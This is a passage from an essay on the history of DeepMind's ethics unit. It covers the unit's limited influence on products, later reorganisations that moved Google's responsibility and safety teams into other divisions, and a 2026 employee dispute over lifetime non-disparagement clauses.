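There seems to be no public record of the unit's research leading DeepMind to stop, delay or alter a product or contract. This is the critics' strongest point, but it does not prove that the unit had no influence, because useful advice inside a company is often never made public, and a project abandoned early may never become known.

The closest case involving the research is Sparrow, an experimental chatbot that DeepMind described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Its developers trained it to follow written rules, such as not making harmful generalisations about groups of people, and drew partly on the 2021 list of risks when writing them. So the research did affect how DeepMind's engineers built a system. But Sparrow was a research prototype and never became a product, so putting ethics into practice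 there required fairly little sacrifice.

An internal review helped shape the public release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind (2022) credited this kind of work to a committee that met every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations. This is evidence of ethical review at the company, but not that the unit's research changed a decision.

The transfer of Streams to Google, announced in November 2018, fell squarely within the unit's subjects of privacy and accountability. MIT Technology Review thought the move weakened DeepMind's repeated promise not to share data with its parent. There is no sign that the unit opposed the transfer or was asked about it. Its silence is not very damning, since the health work had its own reviewers, but it does make the unit look marginal to one of the company's most sensitive decisions.

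An office can have power without a veto. Biddle and colleagues define power as the ability to get others to do something they would not otherwise do. To have power within an organisation, they argue, an office must help the organisation cope with uncertainty, be difficult to replace, and be central to other departments' work. The unit plausibly met the first two conditions, at least on paper. The social effects of AI were uncertain, and the specialists Suleyman wanted beside DeepMind's engineers would have had expertise that the engineers lacked.

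It is doubtful that the unit was central to DeepMind. The company's undated job advertisement, *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, describes a team that worked with projects across the company, and the successful applicant was to help the life sciences teams write ethical guidelines. This suggests more regular contact with researchers than a unit that existed only for show would have had. But an advertisement describes what the employer wants from a job, and there is no way to tell how often the researchers followed the advice.

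Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had much less opportunity to influence anyone than DeepMind's unit did. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 to advise on subjects such as facial recognition, and dissolved it nine days later after employees and outsiders objected to some of its members. Biddle and colleagues consider it a good example of ethics washing because the members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year and could only make recommendations. The six Fellows at DeepMind's unit were in a similar position, but the unit also had full-time staff who published research for years.

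Direct access to senior managers may not give employees much power over a decision when the company wants a contract. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), describes trying, as a researcher there, to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, proposed a framework that he says nobody evaluated, and wrote directly to the chief executive. Google signed anyway. This is one side of a dispute, told by someone who left over it, and the events took place long after the unit's launch.

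### Did the unit replace outside constraint?

The claim that the unit took the place of regulation is the weakest part of the charge. The ICO had ruled before the launch, and its demands on the Royal Free continued afterwards. The unit did not prevent the government from acting either. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics noted in October 2017 that a parliamentary committee had proposed a standing commission on AI a year earlier, and that the Conservative manifesto had promised a commission on data use and ethics. In November the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Nothing suggests that DeepMind's unit was the reason the centre was only advisory.

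Parviainen's broader argument is harder to dismiss. Companies can influence a debate without opposing any particular law, by funding research and choosing which questions get attention. Regulators and ministers might also feel less urgency if the leading companies seem to be dealing with the problem themselves. That effect would be almost impossible to detect for one small unit, but critics would need some evidence of it before blaming DeepMind.

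The limited evidence available counts against the charge of ethics washing. The jury that DeepMind paid for asked for independent external audits, a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions and a right to appeal against them. All three would have put more constraints on companies that build or use AI, including DeepMind.

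## How the unit's work passed into Google's responsibility departments

DeepMind does not appear to have announced that its ethics unit had closed. The name dropped out of use, but the company went on employing people to do similar work, and Google later moved many of them from one department to another. By then "responsibility" had become the usual word for three different jobs, only one of which had clearly been the unit's:

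- Research on social effects is the study of what AI does to people and institutions. It was the unit's main work, and ethics researchers at DeepMind continued it.
- Internal review means deciding whether a particular project fits the company's principles. The unit's staff may have advised on projects, as DeepMind's advertisement for a bioethicist suggests, but other bodies at DeepMind and Google made the formal assessments.
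- Testing means measuring what a model can do before the public gets it, for example whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The unit does not seem to have done any, and most of the models that now need such tests came later. By 2026 this was a job for Google's AI responsibility team.

### The end of the unit

The latest dated evidence of the unit's name being used seems to come from 2019, when DeepMind's podcast introduced Verity Harding as the unit's co-lead. In TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (June 2023), Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, described the company's approach to ethics as having four parts: the scientific method, multidisciplinary teams, shared principles and advice from outside experts. She did not list the unit, which suggests that it no longer existed, though an interview can leave things out.

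It is also unclear when the two co-leads left. Sean Legassick co-wrote DeepMind's December 2021 paper on the risks of language models, so he probably still worked there that year. Harding had left by 2024, when she was directing a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge.

Some of the researchers stayed much longer. Iason Gabriel, the philosopher who wrote about aligning AI with human values, joined DeepMind in 2017. By July 2026 he was leading research on how AGI would affect the economy, politics and social relations, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026). This research is close to the unit's original programme.

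Huxiu also credits Gabriel with more influence on products than anyone has shown for the unit. His work on sycophancy reportedly affected how Google trained Gemini, its main family of AI models. Sycophancy is chatbots' tendency to flatter people because their training rewards them for winning approval. DeepMind also adopted his team's framework for judging AI agents, which weighs the interests of the user, the developer and society as well as the system itself. Outsiders cannot easily check how much difference either made, since Google keeps most details of Gemini's training secret.

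The unit had meanwhile lost its most prominent backer, Mustafa Suleyman, a public face of DeepMind's work on ethics. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reported that DeepMind put him on leave in August 2019, after he had already lost the day-to-day running of its health business. A spokeswoman said he was taking time out "after 10 hectic years". Employees had complained about his management style, and he later apologised for it. He took a job at Google's headquarters in California at the end of 2019 and left Google in January 2022.

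There is no evidence that DeepMind dropped the unit's name because of Suleyman's troubles. Three of the four papers discussed earlier came out after he went on leave, so the research did not depend on him. But the unit had no publicly known guarantee of its budget or legal status, and its survival as a separate body depended on somebody senior wanting it.

In an interview quoted in Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm*, Suleyman admitted "mistakes" in setting up an oversight board and was not sure "that we can say it was definitely successful". He still thought "radical experimentation" with boards, charters and research was essential.

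DeepMind had also sought a legal structure that would give it more independence within Google, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The end of the talks probably mattered more to the unit's successors than the loss of its name, because Google remained free to move DeepMind's ethics staff. A separate legal structure might have let DeepMind decide where they worked and whom they answered to.

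### The Responsibility and Safety Council

The Responsibility and Safety Council handles internal review at Google DeepMind. It assesses research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, adopted in 2018. Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice president of responsibility, have co-chaired it.

The council may date from 2018, the year Ibrahim joined DeepMind, in which case it existed alongside the unit. It is probably the committee that met every two weeks and helped shape the release of AlphaFold, or that committee's successor. In 2023 TNW described, but did not name, an internal review committee of machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security specialists and policy staff. Its members discussed how to spread the benefits of a technology, whether to change the direction of research and which projects needed outside advice.

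By the end of 2023 the council had a much more important job. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024) reported that the council, rather than Google's older review team, handled the ethical review of Gemini.

It is unclear whether the council can block a project. Its publicly described role is to evaluate and advise, and there seems to be no known case of it stopping a project. The best-documented change to a release came from outside experts. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but it consulted more than 30 specialists, who recommended keeping them, and it agreed. These predictions proved useful because low confidence often indicates a protein with no fixed structure. The advice was good, but it is easier for a company to accept advice to release more than advice to release less.

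Google created its Responsible Innovation team, or RESIN, in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. According to Dave, RESIN prevented the release of image generators and voice synthesis software that people could have used to make deepfakes. The team had about 30 staff and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023.

However, most teams could choose whether to consult RESIN, so a team that expected a refusal could avoid asking. Privacy reviews, by contrast, were mandatory for every project at Google.

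Reviewers' decisions also depend on the rules they apply. The AI Principles originally ruled out weapons, but Google removed that pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. An internal council that followed the principles might have had to reject such a contract in 2018 but could have approved it in 2026.

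### The reorganisations of 2023, 2024 and 2026

On 20 April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its AI work. The combined group was named Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023). In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told employees that they needed to work faster and "simplify the way we make decisions", while building AI safely and responsibly. He announced a scientific board to oversee the research but no new body for ethics.

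The existing review committee continued after the merger, so the laboratory still had ethical review, but the laboratory itself changed. DeepMind had been unusually free to do research for its own sake, and according to Huxiu much of that freedom disappeared as Google's future came to depend on its models. Hassabis compared the competition with OpenAI and Microsoft to wartime. The ethics researchers now worked much closer to products with an enormous number of users, but they also had to get hurried colleagues to listen.

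Google gave a different reason for its next change, in April 2024, which moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told staff that the teams were moving "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The move took them from James Manyika, the former Fellow, who oversaw Google Research, to Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind. Pichai expected it to clarify who was accountable and to improve the flow of information between models, products and users.

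According to the same memo, Google had moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, the department that fights abuse of its services. RESIN had undergone a similar change in January, when its founder, Jen Gennai, stepped down as its leader and Google transferred 90% of its staff to Trust and Safety, leaving the rest in place. A spokesman told Dave that this would strengthen the work, but would not say how Google would handle RESIN's reviews in future.

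There was a good argument for moving people closer to the models, because someone who works beside the developers can find a problem while it is still easy to fix and knows which questions to ask. The drawback is that the executives who want to launch a model on time also manage the people checking it.

In 2026 Google moved staff in the opposite direction. That August Hassabis handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reported to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains the messages Pichai and Hassabis sent to employees, Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work". Neither man mentioned the AI responsibility team. Later that month Erin Woo of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would transfer the team of about 90 to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety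 team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganisation to early September.

The team did two of the three jobs described above. It tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and it studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Its members' main worries were that the move would compromise the independence of their research and that they would lose access to the work of Gemini's developers, without which they might not know what to look for, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarised the *Journal*'s report. Staff took these concerns to their managers, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

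Google denied that its safety work would suffer, saying that it was "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together", which would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of its models and products. This makes some sense, since Trust and Safety had been part of global affairs when RESIN's staff joined it in 2024. But two years earlier Pichai had wanted responsibility staff to be close to the models, and Google does not appear to have explained why that had become less important.

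Helen King also gave assurances about the team's remit, publications, computing resources and staffing. These matter because researchers can do little if they cannot publish or lack the computing power to run a large model. But a team could keep all four and still lose touch with the people building Gemini.

Leaving DeepMind could have made the testers more independent in one respect, because the executives in charge of Gemini would no longer manage them. But their new division, global affairs, had its own reason to dislike bad news. It represents Google to governments, and its lobbyists would have a harder job if their own colleagues found that a model could help people make chemical weapons.

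Google had already made the same move with RESIN in 2022, placing it in the compliance office of global affairs for the sake of "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". Some members feared that they would end up protecting Google more than its users. The team carried out its 500 reviews the following year, and it prompted Google to limit the use of personal pronouns by Bard, an early Google chatbot, so that people would be less likely to treat it as human. RESIN clearly still did useful work after joining global affairs, but Google broke the team up within about two years.

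Some research on social effects was done outside global affairs. By late September 2026 the DeepMind Institute was publishing essays on topics such as economic policy for AGI and how the whole world could benefit from AI. One of them, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), argued that AGI may arrive as societies of cooperating AI agents instead of a single mind, and that people will have to learn to govern them. Manyika is the former Fellow. The institute's subjects would have suited the unit well, but the studies of how chatbots affect their users now belonged to global affairs, the lobbying division.

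### The dispute over speaking out

The Fellows had not signed non-disclosure agreements, but many DeepMind employees had signed contracts with a non-disparagement clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that two researchers resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work, and that British colleagues then checked their contracts for the clause.

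*The Washington Post* reported the resulting protest on 3 November. Dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984* (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). They argued that the public often learns about the harms of AI only because someone inside a company speaks up. British law already gives them some protection, because under the Employment Rights Act 1996 a contract cannot prevent a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. Disclosures to the press, however, must meet stricter conditions than those to an employer or regulator.

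Google replied that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google had stopped including the clause in new contracts but had not changed the old ones. That week an executive told the British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company.

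This was a real concession, but it has the weakness that Powles and Hodson saw in DeepMind's early promises about patient data: the contract still allows what the company has promised not to do. An employee who wants to warn the public about a model must trust future managers to keep the promise. One anonymous employee thought that if Google could not enforce the clause, the clause's purpose was "to basically intimidate people". A promise about criticism also does not necessarily free anyone to reveal confidential test results, which may be what the public most needs to know.

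Speaking up inside the company could also be difficult. Sofia Liguori, one of those who resigned in October, had worked on a Google DeepMind team that looked for socially beneficial uses of AI. She told Breese that a senior manager refused to let her raise Project Nimbus, Google's cloud computing contract with Israel, at a team meeting. She said that when she posted links to news articles about it, the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide", saying its policies prohibited aggressive language. This is her side of the dispute, but it fits the 2024 memo in which Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams and told employees that work was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

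More than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject the Pentagon contract, and Google signed it within hours. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the agreement the "worst-case version" of what the staff had feared in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He later drew on the episode to argue in an essay that trust within a company cannot replace formal oversight.

The history of DeepMind's ethics work gives him a good deal of support. Employees trusted Suleyman, Gennai or Hassabis to protect that work, but each of them gave up the relevant post, and none could bind a successor. Formal arrangements offer little more protection if the company can cancel them. The Independent Reviewers had written terms, but their panel still came to an end. The Information Commissioner's demands on the Royal Free were harder to escape because neither DeepMind nor Google could withdraw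 them.
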